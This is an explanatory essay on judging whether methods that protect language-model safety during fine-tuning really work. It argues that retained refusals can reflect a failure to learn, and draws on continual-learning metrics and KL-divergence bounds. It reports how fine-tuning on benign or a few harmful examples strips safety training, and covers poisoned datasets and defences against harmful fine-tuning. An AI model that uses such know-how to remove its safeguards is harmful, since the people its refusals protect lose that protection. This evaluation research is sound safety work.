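# Mistaking failure to learn for retained safety in research on fine-tuning

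## Why a model that learned little can look like a protected one

Fine-tuning is the further training of a trained AI model on a smaller, more specialised set of examples. Developers use it to turn a general-purpose language model into a maths tutor, a medical assistant or a sorter of news stories. A well-documented side effect is that a model that used to refuse dangerous requests may begin to answer them, even when the new examples contain nothing dangerous. Researchers have proposed dozens of ways to prevent this, and the usual evidence that a method works is that the model still refuses such requests after fine-tuning. But a model that had learned almost nothing from the fine-tuning would also refuse them, so researchers cannot tell from a safety score alone whether the method protected the model or the model simply learned little.

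### Safety training, fine-tuning and LoRA

Developers first train a large language model on a vast body of writing to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). They then train it to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, such as those for help with a weapon. This second round includes safety training. Developers may give the model examples of good answers and refusals, or they may collect people's judgments of which answer is better and train the model toward the preferred kind, as in reinforcement learning from human feedback. The result is the starting model, meaning the safety-trained model before anyone fine-tunes it further.

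Plain fine-tuning, with no protective method added, continues from there with pairs of prompts $x$ and desired answers $y$. The training procedure adjusts the model's weights $\theta$, the billions of numbers that fix its behaviour, so as to minimise

$$-\sum_i \log p_\theta(y_i \mid x_i),$$

which amounts to making the desired answers more probable. Each update moves the weights a small distance. The learning rate sets how far, and one pass through the whole dataset is an epoch. Safety appears nowhere in the sum. If the data are maths problems, any change to the weights that improves the maths answers lowers the sum, whatever it does to the model's refusals.

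Much of the research uses low-rank adaptation, a variant of fine-tuning that takes less compute. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) proposed freezing the original weights and training a small addition to them. For a weight matrix $W_0$ with $d$ rows and $k$ columns, LoRA trains two matrices, $B$ (of size $d \times r$) and $A$ (of size $r \times k$), with $r$ much smaller than $d$ or $k$, and the layer then computes $h = W_0x + BAx$. On GPT-3 this cut the number of trained parameters by a factor of up to 10,000. Training begins with random numbers in $A$ and zeros in $B$, so $BA$ is zero and a model with an untrained LoRA addition is exactly the starting model.

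### Counting refusals and harmful answers

To measure safety, researchers give the model a fixed list of harmful requests and have a judge, usually another language model, mark the replies. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) uses 330 requests, thirty for each of eleven kinds of use prohibited by Meta's and OpenAI's policies, and has GPT-4 score each reply from 1 to 5. Its harmfulness rate is the share of replies that score 5. Some papers call much the same quantity the "attack success rate". Other teams count refusals. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) uses SORRY-Bench, a set of 440 requests whose judge decides only whether the reply gives substantial help. The two measures can disagree because a reply can be harmless without being a refusal, for instance when it explains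 why the idea is dangerous. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026) scores replies both ways and generally finds more compliance than harm.

Qi and colleagues were the first to show that fine-tuning on harmless data can make a model less safe. They fine-tuned two models for one epoch on Alpaca, a public dataset of everyday instructions and answers. The harmfulness rate rose from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama-2-7b-Chat and from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. A deliberate attack had a much larger effect, with ten openly harmful examples raising GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate from 1.8% to 88.8%. But the Alpaca result is more of a problem for honest developers because they have no reason to expect it.

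Later work has confirmed the effect. Fraser and colleagues repeated each fine-tuning run five times with different random seeds, on two models and two datasets, and harmfulness rose substantially in every combination. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned all the weights of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 100 Alpaca examples, and attack success rose from 6.2% to 75.4%. But fine-tuning doesn't always have this effect. When Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained for five epochs on tasks such as school maths and science questions, their two 8-billion-parameter models generally ended about as safe as they began, and one smaller model, which started with a harmfulness rate of 27%, mostly became safer.

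### The protective methods

A protective method is any change to the data, the training objective, the weights or the prompts that aims to keep a model safe through fine-tuning. The easiest is to take smaller training steps; Qi and colleagues found that larger learning rates and smaller batches generally reduced safety more. Other methods add a penalty to the objective that keeps the model near its starting point, either in its weights or, as in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024), in its token probabilities. Projection methods edit the weight update. SafeLoRA, for example, compares a model's weights before and after alignment, treats the difference as the safety-relevant part of weight space, and projects LoRA updates onto it where they deviate too far.

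Developers can also mix safety data, meaning harmful requests paired with refusals, into the training set. When Qi and colleagues added safety data to Alpaca, GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate after fine-tuning fell from 31.8% to 19.7% at best, still well above its rate before fine-tuning. Weight averaging blends the fine-tuned model with the starting model. Other methods alter the training prompts. For example, *LookAhead Tuning* (2025) includes part of the answer in the prompt.

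In *SafeTune*, Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026) count more than thirty methods for repairing or preventing the loss of safety, and complain that researchers typically test each one on their own fine-tuned model, with their own judge and baselines. *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* (2025) describes the advantage of methods that act during fine-tuning: "safety is preserved even when models are adapted to new tasks". A safety score measures whether the model stayed safe, but not whether it adapted to the new task.

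### The faulty inference

Stripped down, the argument for a protective method often runs like this:

1. Researchers fine-tuned a model with method M.
2. The model's safety score stayed high.
3. Therefore M protected the model's safety.

Both premises can be true and the conclusion false. Protecting safety through fine-tuning means keeping it while the model learns something, and both premises could be true of a model that learned nothing. The argument is stronger if we add that plain fine-tuning on the same data lowered the safety score, since that shows M made a difference. But M could have made that difference by keeping the model from learning.

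The extreme case is a model that has not been trained at all. If a LoRA addition is attached to the starting model and training stops before the first update, $BA$ is zero, so every output and the harmfulness rate are the same as the starting model's. This "method" gets a perfect score on retention (how much of the starting model's safety behaviour remains) but zero on acquisition (the improvement on the new task).

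Many protective methods have a setting that returns the starting model unchanged. This happens when the learning rate is zero, the penalty on change is overwhelming, the entire update is projected away, or the starting model gets all the weight in the average. Intermediate settings produce models between the starting model and an ordinarily fine-tuned one, and a reader can't tell from the safety score alone how little a model has changed.

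The same thing is visible in the mathematics of a recent method. Entesari and Fazlyab (2026), in *Beyond Average Safety*, compare the model's loss on each safety example with the loss of the starting model $\theta_0$ on that example:

$$\Delta \ell_i(\theta) = \ell_i(\theta) - \ell_i(\theta_0).$$

Their procedure lowers the loss on the new task while allowing $\Delta \ell_i$ to exceed a threshold $\tau$ on only a small fraction of the safety examples. At $\theta = \theta_0$ every $\Delta \ell_i$ is zero, so the starting model meets this condition before training begins. The formulation is still sound, because the task loss pulls the model away from $\theta_0$. But a report that the condition held, without the task loss, would be compatible with the model never having moved.

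Vishnubhotla and colleagues report a real case that comes fairly close to this. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The starting model solved 45.9% of the problems and gave harmful replies 5.1% of the time. The most accurate LoRA version solved 68.5%, with 6.9% harmful replies. The safest SafeLoRA version gave only 2.5% harmful replies, which on its own looks like complete success. But it solved only 49.7% of the problems, about a sixth of the improvement from ordinary LoRA. SafeLoRA can also let the model learn, since its most accurate version solved 67.8% with 3.2% harmful replies. The two SafeLoRA versions have almost equally good safety scores, and only their accuracy shows that one of them learned little of the task.

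### Three explanations of a good safety score

Suppose plain fine-tuning raised the harmfulness rate and a protected run did not. Researchers would hope this was selective protection, meaning that the model learned the task about as well as it would have without protection, and the method kept that learning from disturbing its refusals. A developer who wants a safe maths tutor needs this explanation to be true.

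The method may have preserved safety only by limiting all the effects of training, the gains in maths as well as the damage to refusals. If so, a lower learning rate or an earlier stop might have done just as well. An experiment by Fraser and colleagues gives this some support. They had Llama-3.2-1B answer the questions in two instruction datasets, then fine-tuned it on its own answers, so the procedure was the same but the material contained little that was new. Without any protective method, the model was much less harmful than after training on human-written answers, and on one dataset it became slightly safer after the first epoch. The experiment used only one small model, and self-written answers differ from human ones in style as well as novelty, but the result is what one would expect if safety loss depends on how much there is to learn.

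The published numbers often aren't enough to tell which of these two explanations is right. In experiments by Guo and colleagues, LoRA looked like a strong protection at 100 Alpaca examples, with attack success at 2.4% against 75.4% for full fine-tuning. At 5,000 examples, attack success with LoRA was 44.8%. They take this to mean that LoRA limits harmful drift until the drift accumulates. That may be right, but they tested the models on general knowledge and reading, never on the instruction-following that Alpaca teaches, so the LoRA model at 100 examples may have learned very little yet.

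The remaining explanation is faulty measurement, where a model scores well but isn't safe, or is safe only because it answers poorly or not at all. Qi and colleagues noticed that extra epochs on Alpaca didn't always raise harmfulness further, and suggested that overfitting had made the model worse at answering any request, including harmful ones. Seth and colleagues point out that a model that refuses every request, even harmless ones, would also score well on a simple count of refusals. Judges also err in the other direction. After training on multiple-choice questions, some of Vishnubhotla and colleagues' models replied to harmful requests with a single letter, and the judge marked many of those replies unsafe.

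More than one of these explanations can be true at once. A method might protect the model a little but suppress learning a lot, and damage to the model might make the method look even more protective. Task scores help distinguish selective protection from reduced learning. Detecting a bad measurement takes other checks, such as reading the model's replies and trying harmless prompts.

### Small change is not failure to learn

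A small, well-placed change can be enough for a model to learn most of a task, so a method that keeps the model close to its starting point doesn't necessarily stop it from learning. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) trained just thirteen parameters, 26 bytes in all, with reinforcement learning and raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score on GSM8K from 76% to 91%. Training the same thirteen parameters on worked solutions raised it only to 83%, so how much a model can learn from a tiny change depends on the kind of training. The model may also have seen similar problems during its original training, which would make the task easier to unlock than to learn from scratch. In *RL's Razor* (2025), models trained with reinforcement learning did about as well on new tasks as models trained with supervised fine-tuning, and they forgot less of what they could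 do before.

A small change in a model's weights doesn't guarantee safety either. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, argue that safety depends on a few directions in weight space, and that a small movement along them does a lot of damage. Lu, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Anchor*, trained a model on harmful examples while keeping its weights close to their starting values, and it still became harmful. The distance a model's weights have moved is therefore a poor measure of what it has learned or lost, and both need to be measured directly.

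### When failure to learn is the goal

In related research on defending models against attackers who deliberately fine-tune them on harmful material, a model that learns nothing counts as a success. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* (2024) calls a model resistant if its performance on the harmful task stays below a set level however the attacker trains it. The strong version requires this for any number of training steps. The paper treats trainability, the ability to learn harmless tasks at roughly the usual speed, as a separate and optional condition, on the grounds that a model nobody can fine-tune is still safe from this attack. More recent work tends to aim for both resistance and trainability. The method in *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026), for instance, is meant to slow harmful fine-tuning while largely keeping the model trainable on harmless data.

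Poisoned datasets belong partly to each line of research. Entesari and Fazlyab tested their method mainly on mixtures in which half the examples were harmful, and a good defence should keep the model from learning those. The other half came from ordinary tasks such as school maths. An honest user would want the model to learn these, so a defence that blocked learning from both halves would have failed that user.

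## How to measure learning and retention together

Researchers in continual learning, the study of models that learn one task after another, met this problem long before chatbots were fine-tuned. A neural network that trains on a new task often loses its ability at an earlier one, which is called catastrophic forgetting. Making the network harder to change reduces the forgetting, but it then learns the new task badly. This trade-off between keeping what a learner knows (stability) and learning what is new (plasticity) is called the stability–plasticity dilemma, a name that goes back to work by Gail Carpenter and Stephen Grossberg in 1987. Fine-tuning a safety-trained model is a small case of the same dilemma, with safety as the old task and maths or medicine as the new one, so the measures used in continual learning apply with few changes.

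### Forgetting and intransigence

Most of these measures start from a table of test scores. A model trains on tasks 1 to $T$ in order, and after each one researchers test it on all of them. Let $a_{k,j}$ be its accuracy on task $j$ after training on tasks 1 to $k$. Then $a_{j,j}$ is its accuracy on a task just after learning it, and $a_{T,j}$ is what remains at the end. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, defined backward transfer as the average change between those two moments:

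$$\text{BWT} = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{j=1}^{T-1}\left(a_{T,j} - a_{j,j}\right).$$

A large negative value means catastrophic forgetting. Riemer, Cases and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Learn without Forgetting by Maximizing Transfer and Minimizing Interference*, report it beside learning accuracy, the average score on each task just after the model has learned it:

$$\text{LA} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{j=1}^{T} a_{j,j}.$$

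Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues (2018), in *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning*, measure forgetting from the model's best earlier score instead:

$$F_{k,j} = \Big(\max_{i<k}\, a_{i,j}\Big) - a_{k,j}.$$

Backward transfer and the forgetting measure can disagree. Suppose a model trains on four tasks in sequence, and its accuracy on the first task after each one is 0.7, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5. Backward transfer shows a loss of 0.2, because it compares the final accuracy with the accuracy right after training on the first task. The forgetting measure shows a loss of 0.3, because it compares the final accuracy with the highest earlier accuracy, which came after training on the second task.

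Chaudhry and colleagues also introduced a measure of the failure to learn. Intransigence is the shortfall on the new task against a reference model with accuracy $a_k^*$:

$$I_k = a_k^* - a_{k,k}.$$

The reference model trains on the data from all tasks at once. Zero intransigence means the model learned the new task as well as the reference did, and a negative value means the earlier tasks helped.

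One experiment split a set of handwritten digits into five pairs, trained a small network on one pair at a time, and had it choose among all the digits seen so far. Without protection, average forgetting was 0.62 and intransigence, the failure to learn new material, was 0.29 on the last pair. Adding elastic weight consolidation, which penalises changes to the weights that mattered most for earlier tasks, cut forgetting to 0.08. That looks like a near-complete success, but intransigence rose to 0.77. When the network also kept ten old examples of each digit, forgetting was 0.14 and intransigence only 0.22, so most of that failure to learn wasn't needed to limit forgetting.

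### Why little learning looks like little forgetting

A model can't lose much of what it never learned. An appendix to *Dark Experience for General Continual Learning* (2020) warns that any method that restrains learning of the current task can show high backward transfer and still finish with low accuracy.

Results from Riemer and colleagues show how badly a retention score can mislead when read without a measure of learning. They trained networks on the characters of fifty alphabets, one alphabet at a time. A network with no protection against forgetting lost only 1.02 points of accuracy on average between learning an alphabet and the end of training, but it had little accuracy to lose, averaging 5.38% just after learning each alphabet. The method of Lopez-Paz and Ranzato, which stores old examples and alters updates that would hurt performance on them, had the best backward transfer in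 the comparison, gaining 14.19 points after the initial learning. But it also had the lowest accuracy just after learning, 3.86%, and finished at 18.03%. Riemer and colleagues' own method gained only 6.11 points but finished at 75.23%.

Wang, Michel and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Plasticity in Online Continual Learning via Collaborative Learning*, isolate the effect with two imaginary learners and five tasks. The stronger learner scores 30%, 25%, 20%, 15% and 10% on the tasks as it learns them, and ends at 10% on all five. The weaker one scores exactly half as much throughout. Average forgetting is 12.5 points for the stronger learner and 6.25 for the weaker, so the weaker one looks twice as good at remembering, although both lost the same proportion of what they had. Relative forgetting corrects this by dividing by the earlier score:

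$$\text{RF}_j^k = \max_{i \in \{1,\dots,k\}}\left(1 - \frac{a_{k,j}}{a_{i,j}}\right).$$

Averaged over the five tasks, it is 42% for both learners.

Relative forgetting (RF) removes the weak learner's advantage, but it doesn't show that the learner is weak. Both learners get 42%, though one knows twice as much as the other. Relative forgetting should therefore be reported with learning accuracy (LA). Wang and colleagues suggest that final accuracy is roughly $\text{LA} \times (1 - \text{RF})$. For their stronger learner this gives 11.6%, while the true figure is 10%, but the formula shows that a model can end up with low accuracy either by forgetting or by never learning. Some researchers now report the whole set of measures. *A continually expandable foundation model for brain MRI* (2026), for instance, defines learning accuracy, backward transfer, both kinds of forgetting and intransigence.

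Forgetting scores can also show forgetting in a model that never learned anything. *New metrics for analyzing continual learners* (Michel, Chierchia and colleagues, 2023) calculates the score of a classifier that guesses at random. As new tasks add more classes to choose from, its accuracy falls from 50% to 10%, which the standard formula counts as 16 points of average forgetting. Fine-tuning studies can avoid this change in difficulty by using the same safety prompts before and after training.

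### Two shares for fine-tuning

With one old task and one new one, two ratios are enough. Let $A$ be accuracy on the new task and $H$ the harmfulness rate, with subscripts 0 for the starting model, $p$ for plain fine-tuning and $m$ for the protective method:

$$\text{share of gain kept} = \frac{A_m - A_0}{A_p - A_0}, \qquad \text{share of safety loss avoided} = \frac{H_p - H_m}{H_p - H_0}.$$

Plain fine-tuning now serves as the reference model, so $A_p - A_m$ is the method's intransigence. The rise in harmfulness, $H_m - H_0$, corresponds to forgetting.

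The share of gain kept is undefined when plain fine-tuning leaves accuracy unchanged, because there is no gain to keep. The share of safety loss avoided is undefined when plain fine-tuning leaves harmfulness unchanged, as it roughly did for the 8-billion-parameter models in Vishnubhotla and colleagues' experiments. If plain fine-tuning lowers accuracy or makes the model safer, the formulas still give a number, but it is no longer a share of gain kept or loss avoided. Very small differences are nearly as bad. If harmfulness rises from 5% to 6% under plain fine-tuning and a method holds it at 5.5%, the method has avoided half the loss, but on a list of 330 requests that half is only one or two replies.

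The first formula requires an accuracy score, which some datasets don't have. Vishnubhotla and colleagues point out that Alpaca, which is used in much of the research on lost safety, has no standard measure of whether a model has learned from it. They argue that safety comparisons should be tied to a specific capability goal, and their main experiments use tasks whose answers a program can check.

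### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, a starting model answers 40% of a set of medical questions correctly and gives harmful replies to 5% of unsafe prompts. Plain fine-tuning raises these rates to 70% and 15%. Two teams each propose a protective method, and someone also saves a copy of the model partway through plain fine-tuning.

| Model | Task accuracy | Harmfulness rate | Share of gain kept | Share of safety loss avoided |
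|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 40% | 5% | 0% | 100% |
| Plain fine-tuning | 70% | 15% | 100% | 0% |
| Method A | 46% | 6% | 20% | 90% |
| Method B | 68% | 7% | 93% | 80% |
| Plain fine-tuning, stopped early | 46% | 6% | 20% | 90% |

Method A scores best on safety alone, but the last row shows that it has protected nothing. Plain fine-tuning passes through the same point, 46% accuracy and 6% harmfulness, on its way to 70% accuracy, so developers could get the same results by stopping early. Reporting the share of gain alongside safety would not be enough to show this, because method A's team could still argue that it gives up some learning for a lot of safety, and that some developers would accept that trade.

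Researchers have to compare Method A with an early-stopped run of the plain model at the same accuracy, because the shares alone don't show whether the method helped. Method A keeps 20% of the gain and avoids 90% of the loss. These add up to more than 100%, but that would show a benefit only if harmfulness rose in proportion to accuracy during plain fine-tuning. In this example, the plain model loses one point of safety over its first six points of accuracy gain and nine over the next twenty-four, so stopping it early gives the same result as Method A. In other training runs, harmfulness may rise faster early on instead.

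Method B looks much better, but the table is inconclusive here too, because it includes no plain run at 68%. If a plain run stopped at 68% had a harmfulness rate of 14%, method B's rate would be half that, and early stopping couldn't explain the difference. A plain run with a lower learning rate might still do as well as method B.

### The trade-off curve and its cheap baselines

When methods are compared at a single setting, luck or a convenient choice of setting can affect the result. A trade-off curve shows the most safety a method retains at each level of task learning. To draw one, researchers train models at many settings, plot each model's task score on the horizontal axis and its safety on the vertical axis, and keep the models that no other model beats on both. A method protects safety at the task scores where its curve lies above the curve for plain fine-tuning.

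Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, use a similar comparison for image classifiers. They wanted to know whether a fine-tuned classifier still works on unusual images, such as sketches, and more accurate classifiers tend to do better on those anyway. So they subtract the score that a model's ordinary accuracy predicts:

$$\rho(f) = \text{Acc}_{\text{shift}}(f) - \beta(\text{Acc}_{\text{ref}}(f)),$$

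where $\beta$ is the trend among baseline models. For fine-tuning and safety, $\beta$ would be the safety of plain fine-tuning at the same task accuracy. For method A the difference is zero.

A plain curve needs more than one kind of plain run, or it will be too easy to beat. Early stopping adds points with the least extra compute, since one training run yields many saved copies that only need to be tested. But it can be a weak baseline. Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, trained models at a high learning rate and saw severe forgetting begin early, so training for fewer epochs wouldn't have prevented it. In Vishnubhotla and colleagues' experiments, safety generally worsened during the first two epochs and improved later, so stopping early could have produced a less safe model than continuing.

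Each learning rate needs its own training run, and lowering the rate affects both learning and retention. *DataRx* (2026) fine-tuned three models on seven tasks at two learning rates, one ten times the other, and the higher rate generally gave better accuracy but risked more damage to safety. The tradeoff can strongly favour a lower rate. When Joshi and colleagues taught a 7-billion-parameter model to use software tools, a lower learning rate and smaller batches reduced the score on the new task by 1.03 points but preserved 9.27 points on a set of older abilities. If a protective method had been compared only with the higher learning rate, it could have been credited with nine points that plain fine-tuning can also preserve. In *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026), however, simply reducing the rate lessened forgetting but didn't reach competitive accuracy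 on the new task.

Interpolation mixes the weights of the starting model, $\theta_0$, with those of the fine-tuned one, $\theta_1$:

$$\theta_\alpha = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_0 + \alpha\,\theta_1.$$

Moving $\alpha$ from 0 to 1 traces a whole curve of learning against retention from a single training run. Mixing weights this way isn't guaranteed to work, because a neural network's output doesn't change in proportion to its weights, and mixing two unrelated networks usually gives a useless one. But it tends to work when one network was fine-tuned from the other. Wortsman and colleagues found that it beat both penalties on change and choosing among the checkpoints saved during a run. Because weight averaging takes so little compute, any more elaborate protective method ought to beat it.

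However, a model can do better than the interpolation curve. *Model soups* (2022) reports models beyond such curves, made by averaging several fine-tuned models. The paper also describes an earlier observation that these curves are often similar across training settings, which had suggested that no choice of settings could do better.

### How one combined score hides a failure to learn

Averaging old and new abilities into one score can reward a model for failing to improve its features. Kim and Han (2023), in *On the Stability-Plasticity Dilemma of Class-Incremental Learning*, showed this by deliberately exploiting the flaw. They trained an image classifier on 500 classes and froze everything except its last layer, which then learned another 500 classes in five steps. The classifier could still name new classes, but the features it extracted from images never improved. It nevertheless beat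 all but one of the existing methods they compared on the field's two standard scores, with an average accuracy of 67.2% across the steps and 60.5% at the end.

They also tested whether the existing methods had learned better features. For each method, they froze the network from before the five steps and the one from after, then trained a fresh last layer on each with all 1,000 classes, so that any difference had to come from the features. Five of the methods ranged from a loss of 0.3 points to a gain of 1.0, while a network with access to all the data gained 10.4. Little of this was visible in the standard scores. *PASS++* (2024) reports a similar case in which a rival method had a notable average score but only 44.32% accuracy on the newest classes, where *PASS++* reached 78.80%.

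Safety research is open to the same mistake because studies often run several safety tests and only one test of the new task. In the invented example, suppose a leaderboard averages task accuracy with four safety tests, and each model gives the same share of harmless replies on all four. Plain fine-tuning then scores 82, method A scores 84.4, and the starting model scores 84 without any fine-tuning.

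Giving learning and retention equal weight reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Joshi and colleagues choose training settings by adding the change in new-task accuracy to the change in older abilities. A model that hasn't been fine-tuned scores zero on this sum, and so does one that gains ten points and loses ten. They publish both changes, so readers can tell these cases apart. But their measure of older abilities is an average over nine categories, two of them about safety. If refusals fell by 18 points and everything else held steady, that average would drop by only two points.

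They also compare the largest gain each method achieves within a set limit on forgetting, which makes it harder for a method to score well by learning little. The result can depend heavily on the limit. On bar exam questions, with two points of forgetting allowed, plain fine-tuning gained 7.3 points and a method in which the model learns from its own answers gained 8.6. With three points allowed, plain fine-tuning still gained 7.3, but the other method gained 18.5. A study that reported only the two-point limit would have found the methods about equal.

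### Two scores that are easy to misread

Many papers on protective methods report a "utility" score, often from a test of general knowledge such as MMLU, and take a steady score as proof that the model is still useful. It may well be, but if the starting model already did well on the test and the fine-tuning data taught something else, the score measures retention of another old ability, and a model that was never fine-tuned would pass too. Whether a test measures learning or retention depends on how it relates to the training data. Joshi and colleagues count MMLU among the older abilities in their main experiments, but in another experiment they train on it, and there it does measure learning. They also chose new tasks on which the starting models had room to improve, since otherwise a method could seem to retain abilities "simply because it learns little".

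The other misreading is to treat a gain in safety as exceptionally good retention. If a model ends up safer than it began, its harmfulness rate is below $H_0$ and the share of safety loss avoided exceeds 100%. A model can't retain more safety than it had, so the excess is a gain, perhaps because the method trained the model on new refusals. When results are averaged, that gain can hide a loss elsewhere. A method that scores 130% on one model and 70% on another averages 100%, although the second model still suffered 30% of the safety loss the method was meant to prevent. If the method adds safety data, a useful control is to train the starting model on that data alone and measure how much safer it becomes.

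### What a fair comparison requires

A claim that a method protects safety while a model learns needs a comparison that meets these conditions:

1. The study measures acquisition on the task that the fine-tuning data teach, and the starting model has room to improve on it.
2. Plain fine-tuning clearly improves the task score and clearly reduces safety. Otherwise there is no gain to keep or no loss to avoid.
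3. The study compares safety at equal acquisition, preferably at several levels.
4. Plain fine-tuning gets as much tuning as the protective method, and the baselines include early stopping, lower learning rates and interpolation.
5. All models face the same safety prompts and the same judge, their replies make sense, and the differences are larger than those between repeated runs.
6. The study reports learning and safety separately, and counts any safety beyond the starting model's as a gain.

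## What theory says about change, learning and lost safety

A short proof shows that a method that limits how much a model changes also limits how much safety the model can lose, whether or not the method does anything else useful. A similar proof shows that a model cannot learn some tasks without changing a lot.

### A small change can only do limited damage

For a given prompt $x$, let $P_0(y \mid x)$ be the probability that the starting model gives the reply $y$, and $P_\theta(y \mid x)$ the same probability for the fine-tuned model. KL divergence measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are:

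$$D(P_\theta \,\|\, P_0) = \sum_y P_\theta(y \mid x)\,\log\frac{P_\theta(y \mid x)}{P_0(y \mid x)}.$$

With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. The divergence is zero when both models give every reply with the same probability.

Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, states that the probabilities two models give to any set of replies differ by at most $\sqrt{D/2}$. The replies a judge would mark as harmful are one such set. So on each prompt, the chance of a harmful reply can move by at most $\sqrt{D/2}$. Averaging over a list of safety prompts preserves the inequality, because an average of square roots never exceeds the square root of the average. If $d$ is the average divergence on those prompts and $H$ the harmfulness rate, then

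$$|H_\theta - H_0| \le \sqrt{d/2}.$$

For $d = 0.02$, the limit is $\sqrt{0.01} = 0.1$, or ten percentage points, so a model that started with 5% harmful replies can't end above 15%.

The proof does not depend on how the method kept $d$ small, so the bound applies equally to a tiny learning rate and a carefully designed penalty.

The bound applies to whole replies, and the divergences of successive tokens add up. An average of 0.02 nats per token over a reply of 100 tokens comes to 2 nats, where the bound is 100 percentage points and guarantees nothing. A large divergence also doesn't imply a loss of safety, because a model that learns to refuse in different words may have moved far from the starting model without becoming any more harmful.

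### Learning an unfamiliar task takes a large change

Now sort the replies to a task's prompts into correct and incorrect ones. Merging outcomes into groups can't increase KL divergence, so if the starting model succeeds with probability $q$ and the fine-tuned model with probability $p$, then

$$D(P_\theta \,\|\, P_0) \ge p\log\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-q}.$$

The same holds for averages over many prompts. Raising success from 0.1% to 30% therefore requires at least

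$$0.3\log\frac{0.3}{0.001} + 0.7\log\frac{0.7}{0.999} \approx 1.711 - 0.249 = 1.46 \text{ nats}.$$

If a model starts with a 0.1% chance of answering each prompt correctly, it could in principle learn with exactly this much change, by making each correct answer 300 times as likely and each wrong one about 30% less likely. Real training will usually change the model more, since it also alters style and wording.

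The divergence needed for a gain depends heavily on where the model starts. Going from 40% to 70%, as in the invented medical example, needs only 0.18 nats. The divergence needed also depends on the direction in which it is measured. With the two models swapped in the formula, going from 0.1% to 30% needs at least 0.35 nats, so a limit of one nat would rule out this gain in the original direction but not necessarily in the swapped one.

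If a developer holds the KL divergence on the task's own prompts to 0.02 nats, a model that starts at 0.1% accuracy can't get above about 1.2%, however long it trains. This may partly explain why a KL penalty prevented models from learning an arithmetic task in experiments on emergent misalignment (broad harmful behaviour that appears after training on a narrow, flawed dataset).

The grouping inequality also tightens the safety bound. For a starting harmfulness rate of 5% and a divergence of 0.02, it lowers the upper bound on the harmfulness rate from 15% to about 9.9%.

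### Why these bounds don't prove a trade-off

The safety bound concerns divergence on safety prompts, and the learning bound concerns divergence on the task's prompts. Neither proof connects the two. A model could satisfy both bounds while diverging by 1.46 nats on arithmetic problems and not at all on requests for weapons, as it would if selective protection worked perfectly.

Change on the new task and change on safety prompts are connected because the network uses the same weights for every prompt. Limiting how far the weights move therefore restrains both. A KL penalty on safety prompts alone is more selective, though the model may still change on harmful requests that don't resemble those prompts. The two kinds of change do seem to be related in practice, since *RL's Razor* found that divergence on the new task predicts how much a model forgets elsewhere.

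A theorem showing that learning must reduce safety would have to give a lower bound on the safety lost for a given gain on the task. Three recent papers offer theories of how fine-tuning affects safety, but none proves such a bound.

### Upper limits on both losses

*Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) analyses two strategies. One mixes safety data into the training set with a weight $\lambda$, and the other keeps the model's parameters within a distance $\epsilon$ of their starting values. For each strategy, the paper bounds a safety gap and a capability gap, which are the amounts by which the model's loss on safety data and on capability data exceeds the lowest possible loss. Each gap is an average KL divergence from the ideal answers to the model's.

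When the developer mixes in safety data, their bound on the capability gap is

$$G_f \le \lambda \sum_{x \,\in\, \text{both datasets}} \hat{D}(x)\; D\big(\hat\mu(x) \,\|\, \mu_f(x)\big).$$

Here $\hat D(x)$ is the frequency of prompt $x$ in the safety data, $\hat\mu(x)$ is the distribution of answers to $x$ in the safety data, and $\mu_f(x)$ is the distribution of answers to $x$ in the task data. Only prompts that appear in both datasets contribute to the sum, so if the datasets share none, the sum is zero and the safety data cause no loss of capability.

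The proof compares the trained model with an ideal one that gives the task's answers on task prompts and the safety data's answers on all others. It assumes that the network can represent such a clean split and that training finds the best solution. Both assumptions are doubtful for a real model. A question about pesticides and a request for a nerve agent are different prompts, but training on one can easily change the answer to the other.

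Under the strategy that limits the distance from the starting model to $\epsilon$, the safety gap grows by at most $L_s\,\epsilon$, where $L_s$ is the steepest rate at which the safety loss can rise near that model. The capability gap shrinks by at least $\|g\|^2/(2L_f')$, where $g$ is the gradient of the task loss at the start and $L_f'$ bounds how fast that gradient changes. This second result holds only if $\epsilon$ is at least $\|g\|/L_f'$. For a smaller $\epsilon$, the guaranteed reduction is only $\epsilon\|g\|/2$. So tightening the limit reduces both how much safety can be lost and how much learning is guaranteed.

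All of these are upper bounds on what the model loses or fails to learn. They imply that learning may reduce safety but not that it must, although the paper's abstract calls the loss of safety inevitable as an empirical matter. Kwak, Alssum and colleagues (2025) dispute that empirical claim in *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning* and attribute many safety problems to poor training choices rather than an inherent trade-off.

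The experiments provide little evidence about refusals. Chen and colleagues "aligned" a base version of Llama-2-7B on Orca, a general set of instructions and worked answers. They then fine-tuned it with LoRA on other data and defined the safety gap as the rise in its loss on 20,000 Orca examples. This is a reasonable test of how well a model retains earlier training, but a model could do badly on it and still refuse every dangerous request.

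### Curvature that bends training toward damage

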